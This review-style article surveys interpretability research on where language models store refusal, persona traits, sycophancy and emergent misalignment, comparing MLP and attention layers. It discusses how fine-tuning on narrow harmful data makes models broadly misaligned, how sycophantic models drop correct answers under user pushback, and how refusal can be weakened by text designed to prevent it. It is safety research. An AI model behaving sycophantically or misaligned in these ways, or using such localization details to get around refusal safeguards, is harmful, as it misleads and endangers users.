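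The effects of adapter placement don't simply add up. Attention adapters and MLP adapters each improved Qwen's maths accuracy, but training both together lowered it to 14.8 percent. Borobia and colleagues suspect that the two sets of adapters learned incompatible changes. The bad result for the combination doesn't mean that either component is a bad place to learn, and a bad result for one component is similarly poor evidence that nothing could be stored there.

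### Adapters in attention, effects in MLPs

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, the adapters were only on attention's query, key and value projections. Training left the MLP weights unchanged, so they stored none of what the fine-tuned models learned. The paper still found that the MLPs mediated 58.4 percent of the effect, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they stored most of what was learned.

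The researchers trained rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. They then intervened on the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred token changed. The MLPs accounted for 57.3 to 59.5 percent of the change on every dataset.

A small example shows how unchanged weights can have such a large effect. Suppose an attention adapter learns to write 1 unit in the direction of a new answer, where the original model wrote nothing. A frozen MLP responds to that direction by adding 3 more units, so the answer's score rises by 4. Restoring the MLP's old output removes three quarters of the rise, although all the learning took place in attention. In a deep network, several MLPs can pass on the same change, and testing layers one at a time credits each one with it.

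A second experiment in the paper follows this route more directly. The researchers recorded each layer's output with the adapter off, then put these outputs, one at a time, into a run with the adapter on. This time the MLPs' share was 62 to 64 percent, but in the model without any adapter it was already 56 to 60 percent. Most of the MLPs' majority therefore reflects how much this model relies on its MLPs in general, and fine-tuning raised their share by only about 4 to 6 points.

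The paper describes the result as mediation and explains that the adapters are in attention. It still suggests that the MLPs' large share could help researchers choose which projections to adapt. Its data can't support that suggestion, because it never compares attention adapters with MLP adapters.

We know where the learned information is in this case because the researchers chose which weights could change, but in pretraining every weight could change, so we don't know where the facts learned then are stored. Causal tracing found a large MLP effect at the subject of a sentence in GPT-2 XL, and MLPs may well store those facts. But the LoRA result shows that MLPs can account for most of an effect without storing any of the learned information.

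Switching off trained weights is a better way to find out which ones matter. When the researchers disabled one type of adapter at a time, the value projection accounted for about 46 percent of the attention effect, and the query and key projections for about 27 percent each. This fits with the results of Hayou and colleagues, where the value projection did well in mixed placements.

Measuring mediation can still help in deciding where to train. The researchers ranked the layers of an unadapted model by how much removing their attention and MLP outputs changed its predictions, then trained adapters only in the top layers. With 12 of 36 layers, this gave a perplexity of 12.3 on Chinese instructions, compared with 16.4 for random layers and 14.1 for the first 12. This is more encouraging than what Hase and colleagues found for editing individual facts. With 28 layers, however, the first 28 did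 better than the selected ones. All of these adapters were in attention, so the experiment tested which depths to train, not whether to train attention or MLPs.

### Safety training with MLP adapters alone

The study of adapter placement most relevant to values concerns refusal. Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that LoRA largely avoids this problem in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, then measured their safety and their performance on maths, science and coding tests.

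In the 14-billion-parameter model, rank-1 adapters on the MLPs alone gave about the same trade-off between safety and reasoning as those on both attention and MLPs, so attention adapters were unnecessary for this result. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test attention adapters alone. They focused on MLPs because they consider these layers mainly responsible for transforming features, and left attention for future work.

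If attention adapters alone worked equally well, the model could learn to refuse through either kind of layer. If they did worse, MLPs would be the better place for this kind of training. Neither result would show where a model that already refuses stores that disposition, because the experiment adds a behaviour instead of locating an existing one. The same limit applies to adapters that make a model misaligned.

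The results within the MLP are also evidence against treating it as a single storage site. Adapters on the up projection alone did as well as adapters on the whole MLP, and better on the coding tests. Adapters on the output matrix did noticeably worse, although this is the matrix that ROME and MEMIT treat as the memory for facts. Depth also mattered. Up-projection adapters in 16 middle layers worked about as well on maths and science as those in all 48 layers, while those in early or late layers gave a worse trade-off.

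A rank-1 adapter on the up projection measures the MLP's input along one direction and changes the neurons' activations in proportion to the result. If attention heads had already added a signal of harmfulness to that input, training MLP adapters alone would succeed even if recognising a harmful request depended heavily on attention.

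## Is refusal located in MLP layers or in attention?

Refusal depends on both MLP layers and attention. Copying the MLP weights of a safety-trained model into a similar model without that training transfers far more refusal than copying the attention weights, although much of this difference may come from the MLPs' greater size. Attention brings information about a harmful request to the position where the answer begins. A study that looks only at MLP layers can therefore show how a model produces a refusal, but not how the information that triggers it reached that position.

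### Copying refusal from one model to another

Copying some of a safety-trained model's weights into a model without safety training can show which weights hold the training's effects. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, which was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples, into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same architecture. They also copied weights from a safety-trained Llama model into Llama-3.1-8B.

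They tested these hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered, using 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They read all the answers themselves and counted explicit refusals.

| Model pair | Benchmark | Refusals with attention weights copied | Refusals with MLP weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
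| | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |
| | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |

The MLP weights also brought unwanted refusals. In the Qwen pair, the MLP hybrid refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt prompts, while the attention hybrid refused none. Neither Llama hybrid refused any harmless prompts, but that test had only five.

A larger test of the Qwen pair, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, gave similar results. The MLP hybrid refused 61 of the harmful prompts and 33 of the harmless ones, while the attention hybrid refused 8 and 2. With this many prompts, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers filtered the prompts in the same way as before, so it may not hold for ordinary prompts.

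Copying weights from one model to another tests where refusal is stored more directly than patching activations does, but it can only locate what differs between the two models. If the base model's attention layers already perform part of the computation behind refusal, this method won't reveal their contribution.

The results also suggest that the trained attention weights matter more than the attention hybrid's score implies. The researchers chose 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model had refused. Together, the two hybrids refused at most 69 of them. Refusing the other 31 or more probably required both the trained attention weights and the trained MLP weights, though chance and the few weights that neither hybrid received, such as the embeddings, may explain some of them. On SGXSTest in the Llama pair, the same calculation leaves at least 26 of 30 prompts that neither hybrid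 refused.

### Do MLPs still win at equal size?

Zong and colleagues did not copy equal numbers of weights into the MLP and attention hybrids, so the MLP hybrids received many more weights from the trained model (about four times as many in the Llama pair).

Another of their experiments allows a rough correction. They divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time, at each step adding the block that produced the most refusals. In the Llama pair, two blocks have 1.4 billion weights, about as many as all 32 attention layers combined (1.3 billion). In the Qwen pair, a single block has 0.8 billion, about as many as all 28 attention layers combined.

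| Model pair | Weights copied | AdvBench | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | All attention layers | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| | First MLP block chosen | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama | All attention layers | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| | First two MLP blocks chosen | 2 | 4 | 1 |

When the MLP and attention components compared are roughly equal in size, the MLPs' lead almost disappears. On the 100 harmful prompts, the best single MLP block produced 13 refusals, compared with 8 for attention.

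This comparison isn't entirely fair either. It favours the MLPs because the search picked the blocks that worked best on these same prompts. It also puts them at a disadvantage, because the attention hybrid received a complete set of trained attention layers, while the MLP hybrid combined trained MLP layers with untrained ones. Counting weights also doesn't account for the fact that safety training may have changed some matrices much more than others.

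Whether to correct for size depends on the question. The uncorrected result is the relevant one for deciding which half of the network holds most of what safety training added, and it points to MLPs. But these data provide little support for the separate claim that MLP weights are especially suited to holding refusal.

### The block at layers 8 to 11

The block of layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated at this depth, but the evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama. On the 100 harmful prompts in the Qwen pair, this block alone produced 13 refusals, while each of the others produced between 4 and 11. In the Llama pair, it produced two refusals on TwinPrompt and one on AdvBench. No block produced any on SGXSTest, so the search selected this one by a tie-break based on other safe answers.

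The blocks' effects are not additive. In the Llama pair, the eight blocks produced 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt when copied separately, but 21 when copied together. Testing one block at a time would have missed most of the effect.

Adding a block could also reduce refusals. On TwinPrompt in the Qwen pair, six blocks gave 24 refusals and all seven gave 19, while unwanted refusals rose from 9 to 11. Zong and colleagues found such drops in five of the six searches. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since the models' answers were partly random and the search always kept the most successful combination. On the larger set of prompts, the drop was only from 64 to 61.

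### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

To refuse harmful requests selectively, a model must have information about the harm and turn that information into a refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures these two steps separately, at the position just before the first word of the answer.

For the first step, which they call harmfulness recognition, they trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, each using the output of a single attention or MLP layer. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance).

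For the second step, refusal writing, they converted the residual stream h into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. They then compared a set R of tokens typical of refusals with a set C typical of compliance:

RES(h) = log Σ(r in R) exp(z_r) − log Σ(c in C) exp(z_c)

A layer's refusal writing is the change in RES when the layer's output is added to the residual stream. To test whether a layer responds to harm in particular, the researchers subtracted its average refusal writing on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones.

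Suppose R contains only "Sorry" and C only "Sure", so that RES is the difference between their scores. On a harmful prompt, an MLP raises RES from −1 to 2, so its writing score is 3. On a harmless prompt, it raises RES from −4 to −3, so its writing score is 1. The difference between the two writing scores, 2, is the part of the MLP's writing that is selective for harm.

Weng and colleagues applied these measures to 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and its post-trained version, which developers had further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In all 36 models, probes on attention outputs had a higher average AUC than probes on MLP outputs, and the gap was largest in the early layers. Post-training did not systematically improve recognition of harm, so the base models already had usable information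 about it.

Post-training did change refusal writing. Summed over layers, the MLPs' selective writing of refusal words rose in all 18 pairs, while attention's rose in 12. After post-training, the MLPs' selective writing exceeded attention's in every model. The MLPs' effect on refusal words grew relative to their effect on other words. Before post-training, they raised refusal words about as much as words from unrelated control lists (a ratio of 1.10), and afterwards about four times as much (4.20). For attention, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 1.63.

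These results don't depend much on which words count as refusals. With alternative word lists in three models, the MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of 12 comparisons. The evidence that post-training moves MLP writing towards the end of the network is weaker. In the main comparison, the last quarter of the layers contributed 23 percent of positive MLP writing before post-training and 64 percent after, but the base and post-trained models received differently formatted prompts. With identical prompts, MLP writing still increased in all six pairs tested, but the last quarter's share rose in only two.

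### Does the signal pass from attention to the MLPs?

To test whether the two steps are connected, Weng and colleagues used pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. While a model processed the harmless prompt, they replaced the outputs of several attention layers with the outputs from the harmful prompt. They then repeated this while keeping the outputs of selected MLP layers, mostly later ones, at their original values.

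| Model, with reasoning off | Harmless prompts refused normally | With attention outputs replaced | With MLP outputs also held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

The figures are out of 100. In the first three models, replacing the attention outputs with those from the harmful prompt caused many more refusals, and holding the MLP outputs fixed prevented most of them. In Qwen3.5-9B, the same replacement did not increase refusals.

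In the first three models, fixing the outputs of later MLP layers removed 27 to 83 percent of the change in RES. Fixing attention outputs in the same layers, as a control, removed at most 19 percent, and in two models it made the change larger. Fixing the outputs of randomly chosen later MLP layers also blocked much of the effect, so the signal seems to pass through many MLPs rather than a few.

The experiment supports a pathway from attention to the MLPs, but it doesn't show that the model first recognises harm in attention. In a request for help building a bomb, the word "bomb" comes before the position where Weng and colleagues took their measurements. Attention has to carry the information to that position, so its advantage in recognition follows partly from the architecture. An early MLP might have marked "bomb" as dangerous before any attention head copied that information. This is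 plausible because Palit and colleagues traced most of a toxicity signal to two features in the first MLP layer.

### What an MLP-only study would find

Someone repeating this work with MLP layers alone would find that MLPs write refusal into the residual stream, and that they do so more after post-training. They would also find that probes on MLP outputs can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and might conclude that the MLPs recognise harmful prompts. But when Weng and colleagues added the MLP outputs to the stream, harmful and harmless prompts became no easier to separate. Adding the attention outputs did make them easier to separate, especially in early layers, but a study of MLPs alone could not make this comparison.

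Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched only MLP neurons because, they write, MLPs are "widely regarded as the primary locus of stored knowledge and behaviors". In three models, they looked for small sets of neurons that produce refusals while the other MLP neurons are inactive. Each set contained less than 1 percent of the neurons and was enough for the model to refuse every harmful request in one test.

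They describe these sets as refusal circuits that work in isolation, but all the attention layers were still running, so the sets could depend on any information that attention supplied. The perfect score also covers only harmful requests, so a set of neurons that made the model refuse everything would have achieved it too.

Separate searches of the same model also produced different sets, with an average overlap of 0.26, where 1 would mean identical sets. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can produce refusals in several ways.

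Their most useful result compares training only the selected neurons with training the same number of randomly chosen ones. Before safety training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 50.3 percent of the prompts in one benchmark. Training the selected neurons reduced this to 5.5 percent, and training the random ones reduced it to 20.3 percent. Training the selected neurons clearly worked better, but training random ones achieved about two thirds of the same reduction.

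### Which layers build the refusal direction?

Many studies of refusal use a single direction in the residual stream. At a chosen layer and token position, researchers average the stream over harmful prompts and subtract its average over harmless ones:

r = mean(x on harmful prompts) − mean(x on harmless prompts)

This is the refusal direction, which can serve as a steering vector. Because the stream is a sum of layer outputs, researchers can also calculate how much each layer contributes to it. If d is the difference between a layer's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt, its share is

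share = (d · r) / (r · r)

For example, let the refusal direction be r = (10, 0). An attention layer with d = (4, 3) contributes 0.4 of r. An MLP layer with d = (−1, 2) contributes −0.1 of r, so it slightly reduces the refusal signal.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, calculated these shares in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. In every model, attention layers made the largest individual contributions. The MLPs' contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLP layers in Qwen3-4B worked against the direction.

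This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that MLPs write refusals, because the type of layer with the largest single contribution may not have the largest total. Siu and colleagues selected 13 attention layers and 32 MLP layers as important across the four models, so many small MLP contributions could add up. Together, the selected layers accounted for only 50 to 63 percent of the direction.

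The refusal direction reflects more than harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about things the model can't know. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike (1 would mean the same direction). The two kinds became distinct mainly in the final layers, where particular attention heads contributed to the difference. A layer that writes in the shared direction may therefore be responding to a lack of knowledge as easily as to harm.

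Once the refusal signal is in the residual stream, attention seems to pass it on without changing which tokens it attends to. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models with refusal directions and traced the effect through later layers. The most important connections led to MLPs, attention's value projections and the final output, and almost none led to queries or keys. Freezing every attention pattern made steering only 8.83 percent less effective.

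A circuit diagram with frozen attention patterns would therefore lose little at this stage. But steering adds the signal directly to the residual stream and skips the steps that normally produce it, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention patterns matter for recognising harm.

### Safety heads and safety neurons

Attention patterns do seem to matter at that earlier stage. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for attention heads whose pattern changes when a request becomes harmful. They compared pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" versus "model". A head's detection score is the average increase in attention from the last token to the changed word when that word is harmful. Chu and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads harmful detection heads.

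Chu and colleagues also identified refusal heads and safety neurons, the attention heads and MLP neurons whose outputs point most strongly in a refusal direction while the model writes its answer. Earlier studies had found that a small number of attention heads are important for safety. Chu and colleagues examined how such heads work together with MLP neurons.

In one test, researchers copied the detection heads' outputs from the harmful prompt into the run on the neutral prompt. In five of six models, this closed 39 to 71 percent of the gap in the refusal heads' activity between the two prompts. The opposite swap closed 20 to 35 percent. In LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were only 18 and 0.7 percent, so most of the signal in that model must reach the refusal heads by another route.

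They then strengthened each group by multiplying its outputs by a fixed factor. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests that included text designed to prevent a refusal.

| Strengthened | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 40 | 27 |
| Detection heads | 97 | 79 | 52 |
| Refusal heads | 92 | 65 | 46 |
| Safety neurons | 96 | 66 | 88 |
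| All three groups | 97 | 87 | 89 |

The safety neurons had by far the largest effect in Qwen2.5, while the detection heads had the largest in Mistral. The comparison isn't exact, because Chu and colleagues doubled the outputs of the top 3 percent of heads but multiplied those of the top 1 percent of neurons by only 1.5. Still, the results give no reason to expect MLPs to always be the best place to strengthen refusal.

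### Do the findings conflict?

Siu and colleagues probably disagree with Weng and colleagues less than it seems. Siu and colleagues measured the refusal direction around the middle of each network, between layers 13 and 19, so their shares leave out what later MLPs do. Weng and colleagues counted a contribution as refusal writing only if it raised the scores of refusal words. Their measure could therefore miss an attention layer that adds a strong signal of harm in the middle of the network if a later MLP turns that signal into words such as "Sorry".

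The weight-copying results also fit a pathway from attention to the MLPs. If the base model's attention layers already deliver information about harm, that would help explain why trained MLP weights alone can produce many refusals, just as adapters on the MLPs alone were enough for safety training.

The results on depth are harder to reconcile. If late MLPs write most of the refusal, copying the later layers should transfer it. In the Llama pair, Zong and colleagues copied the attention and MLP weights of the second half of the network and got no refusals on TwinPrompt or AdvBench. Copying the first half produced 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, so the later layers must have been able to produce refusals without the safety-trained weights once the earlier layers sent them a suitable signal. In the Qwen pair, copying the second half produced 44 refusals on the larger set of prompts,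 while copying the first half produced 24.

The Llama result affects how we interpret the rise in MLP refusal writing after post-training. The rise shows that the MLPs mediate refusal more strongly, but post-training could have caused it by changing weights in earlier layers, including attention layers. Similarly, frozen MLPs mediated most of the effect of adapters placed only on attention.

Applying Weng and colleagues' measures to the weight-copying hybrids would help to separate these possibilities, especially on prompts that the MLP hybrid fails to refuse. If probes detect less information about harm in the hybrid than in the fully trained model on these prompts, the missing attention weights probably help the model recognize harm. If the information is there but refusal writing is weak, the trained attention weights may instead help to deliver the information in a form that the MLPs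 can use.

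## Where do persona traits and misaligned behaviour appear?

When a prompt gives a model a persona, attention has to carry that information to the answer, and in some models a few attention heads matter a great deal. Fine-tuning can store a general tendency to misbehave in a single MLP matrix, though attention heads may still mediate much of the effect. Researchers who look only at MLP neurons can change a model's personality very effectively and still miss what attention does in both prompted personas and fine-tuned misbehaviour.

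### Personality neurons

Wei and colleagues cite work on facts for their claim that feed-forward neurons store personality. They took their method for finding such neurons largely from *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which also searched only MLP layers. One reason Deng, Tang and colleagues give for this is that three earlier studies, two on facts and one on the language a model writes in, had changed models' behaviour by manipulating neurons.

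Deng and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer questions about everyday dilemmas while the prompt described it as, for example, extraverted, and again while the prompt described it as introverted. For each MLP neuron, they computed

δ = P(active | extraverted) − P(active | introverted)

where P is the share of generated tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They kept neurons for which the two shares differed by more than 10 percentage points. This gave about 20,000 neurons per trait, or 4 percent of the model's MLP neurons.

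To make the model extraverted without describing it that way in the prompt, the researchers raised the activations of neurons on the extraverted side and kept those on the introverted side from rising above zero. ChatGPT scored the answers, and the method averaged 9.43 out of 10 across five traits. A detailed description in the prompt did equally well, and fine-tuning reached 9.61. Larger changes to the neurons strengthened the trait but made the text less fluent. The method also slightly lowered most scores on general benchmarks.

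An earlier method that steers attention heads scored only 6.93, but the gap could come from the data used to choose what to steer as easily as from an advantage of MLPs. That method chose its heads using a standard personality questionnaire, while Deng and colleagues chose their neurons using 180,000 examples with open-ended questions, the same kind of question as in the test. Wei and colleagues didn't compare their method with any that steers attention heads.

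The selection method also makes it hard to say what these neurons normally do. As with probes, a neuron that is more active in extraverted answers may produce the trait or respond to a signal that attention has brought from the prompt's description. Deng and colleagues found most of these neurons in the deeper layers, whereas Wei and colleagues, using the same threshold within separate topics, found most in the middle layers.

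*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption in its theoretical analysis. It assumes that adapting a model to a persona updates a particular set of rows in an MLP weight matrix, and derives from this that those rows dominate the persona's effect. This can't count as evidence that personality is located in MLPs, because the derivation starts from that assumption.

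### Persona vectors at each sub-layer

A persona vector is a steering vector for a trait, usually computed from the residual stream. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps personality with vectors for 240 traits, taken from the stream just after the MLP. The stream at that point contains the outputs of every attention and MLP layer before it, so the vectors don't show which kind of layer produced the trait.

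Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, separated the two by computing a vector for the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer:

f = mean(o when the prompt encourages the trait) − mean(o when it doesn't)

Here o is the output of one attention or MLP layer, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five pairs of prompts and 20 questions for each of six traits. The traits were evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a chronic helplessness that the paper calls "loser".

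They then added each vector, multiplied by 2.5, to the output it came from, while prompting the model to act as an ordinary helpful assistant. In Llama, only the attention output in layer 14 strengthened the traits substantially. In Qwen, the same was true of layer 20, or layer 19 for hallucination. Steering MLP outputs had very little effect.

Adding a vector to the output of an attention layer or an MLP is the same as adding it to the residual stream immediately after that layer. The two interventions therefore act on the same stream at almost the same place and differ mainly in the vector added. The result suggests that one attention layer writes a direction that produces the trait, and that no single MLP writes an equally effective one. The experiment didn't quite test whether attention layers are easier to steer than MLPs. Part of the difference may also come from the vectors' lengths.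 The formula multiplies every vector by the same factor, so an MLP whose output differs only a little between the two prompts gets only a small steering vector.

Izawa and colleagues then scored each head in the key layer by the dot product between its contribution to the persona vector and the whole layer's vector. Three heads in each model scored high for all six traits, and steering them one at a time strengthened the traits. The researchers call them style modulation heads.

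They also ran a knockout experiment in Qwen, this time with prompts that asked for the trait. Zeroing the outputs of high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 sharply lowered the trait scores, while zeroing random heads did not. The text stayed coherent, and the model's score on a broad test of knowledge barely changed. These results are stronger evidence than the steering results that the high-scoring heads mediate a persona, because they show what the model loses without those heads.

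### Keeping the text coherent

Steering a model hard enough to change its personality can make its answers incoherent, and knowledge tests are a poor way to detect this. In both models, the knowledge score stayed within half a percentage point for every trait except hallucination, even when steering made the text incoherent.

Izawa and colleagues therefore measured how strongly they could make a model express a trait while an AI judge still rated its coherence at 80 or more out of 100. The table shows the average trait score they could reach while meeting that coherence threshold in three of their tests.

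| Where they added the vector | Humour, Qwen | Helplessness, Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Style modulation heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |

The tests covered both strengthening and suppressing each trait, with 12 tests per model. Steering the selected heads worked best in 11 of the 12 tests in Qwen and 9 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were strengthening evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the stream after attention worked better.

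These results favour a few heads over the whole stream, but they don't compare attention with MLPs. The first row of the table covers the complete residual stream after an MLP has added its output, and this part of the study had no condition that steered the MLP's output alone. The concentration in one layer may also be specific to these two models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several attention layers of Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

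### Sycophancy is readable in MLPs but hard to change there

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) steered attention and MLP outputs under the same conditions in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They studied one form of sycophancy, in which a model answers a question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

In Gemma 3 4B, a linear probe on MLP activations identified sycophantic responses with 97.3 percent accuracy, but steering with the probes' directions gave much better results from attention heads than from MLPs. A study that stopped at the MLP probe might well have located sycophancy in the MLPs. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

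| Steering | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In both models, the MLP probe's direction did about as well as a random one. The improvement from steering attention heads is convincing in Llama but less so in Gemma, because Gemma's percentages seem to come from fewer than 100 correct first answers, and a six-point difference could be chance. Simply instructing Llama to stay truthful also helped, lowering the rate to 37.5 percent.

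In Gemma, the heads whose activations best predicted sycophancy attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's objection and the model's apology. Other heads spread their attention more evenly. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works because it interrupts this flow of information. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing where the heads attend.

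### How an assigned identity reaches the answer

Unlike these two studies, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) followed personas such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student" from the words in the prompt to the answer. Poonia and Jain gave Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions with prompts that differed only in the token naming the persona. They picked questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another, then patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

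The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention layers from 9 to 11 had the largest effects. Patching the first MLP at only the identity token worked nearly as well as patching it at every token. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the output, so later layers must have passed on their contribution. Several attention heads attended strongly to tokens for racial identities, and they attended to them less when the researchers replaced the early MLP activations with ones from a prompt about, say, a good student.

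Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs turn the identity token into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle layers then use. GPT models recall facts in a similar way, with MLPs adding attributes at the subject's position and attention later extracting one of them. Studying only MLP layers or only attention layers would therefore miss part of the process.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what the early MLPs store. The two prompts differ only at the identity token, so replacing the first MLP's output there largely amounts to replacing the word. Restoring that output would help even if the MLP only encoded which word was present and stored nothing about good or bad students. The underlying effects are also tiny. Negative identities such as "bad student" lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.3 percentage points compared with positive ones. Experiments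 on two other small models gave broadly similar results, with a few extra layers standing out in Qwen.

Xu (2026) tested in *As X, Do Y* whether a persona still depends on its description after the model has read it. In Gemma 2 2B, he computed the difference that a persona description makes to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. He then tried to remove the persona by subtracting that difference, and checked the next 80 tokens for words typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer.

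Such words appeared in 16 of 24 answers with the description in the prompt, and still appeared in 15 after the subtraction. When Xu deleted the description itself, they appeared in only one. In the reverse experiment, he inserted the persona's activations into a prompt without the description. This moved the model's predictions only slightly towards those it makes with the description, even when he inserted the activations at several layers.

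Xu infers that the model keeps attending to the persona text as it writes, because no single vector at the end of the prompt seems able to produce the persona. His experiment didn't test this by blocking attention to that text. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into an intention and then puts it into words. According to that paper, models often drift out of character because the requested personality is present but too weak to overcome their usual assistant-like behaviour.

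### Misalignment from one MLP adapter

These personas all came from the prompt or the conversation, but fine-tuning can also give a model a bad character that nobody asked for. A model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports the main finding of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) as follows: GPT-4o had a "misaligned persona" feature before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning activated it.

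Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the smallest change that produces emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on every attention and MLP matrix, 336 adapters in total, using bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 18.8 percent of the time. With only nine rank-1 adapters, all on MLP output matrices, it still did so 11.25 percent of the time. A single rank-1 adapter on one MLP output matrix was enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

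Such an adapter is simple enough to interpret directly because it only adds multiples of a single vector b to the residual stream. In effect, b is a steering vector that the model learned in training. Soligo and colleagues found that, in the model with nine adapters, two mostly controlled bad medical advice and six others seemed to control misalignment in general.

As with other adapters, the researchers chose where these rank-1 adapters would store what they learned. A rank-1 adapter on attention's output projection would also write multiples of one fixed vector into the residual stream, and might work just as well.

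The learned vector's effect also depends on the rest of the network. Soligo and colleagues computed a second direction by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Removing this direction from the residual stream almost eliminated misaligned answers in the nine-adapter model, and cut them from 20.2 to 4.5 percent in a different model fine-tuned to recommend dangerous sports. This direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the vector b of a single adapter in the same layer, but steering with each of the two produced changes in later layers that had a similarity of 0.42. The later layers, whose weights are unchanged, therefore seem to turn two very different vectors into partly similar signals.

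### Five heads that carry misalignment

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found that attention heads also play a large part in misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They put adapters on both attention and MLP matrices.

For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then patched the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the residual stream towards that direction. They tested 368 heads and kept the five with the largest effect. Three of the five were the same in all three copies.

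In the main experiment, the researchers did the reverse. While a fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of five of its attention heads with those the original model would have produced for the same text. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the five selected heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
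|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before. Each figure for the selected heads comes from 144 answers to only nine questions, but in all three models their advantage over random heads was too large for chance to easily explain. The heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Putting the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another restored 59 to 119 percent of their usual effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred.

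Haseeb and Tahir searched only attention heads, so their study could miss the role of MLPs, while the work on personality neurons could miss the role of attention heads. Patching all five heads into the original model produced 22 percent of the full shift towards the misalignment direction for medical advice, 48 percent for finance and 52 percent for sports. The rest of the shift must involve other heads, MLPs or both.

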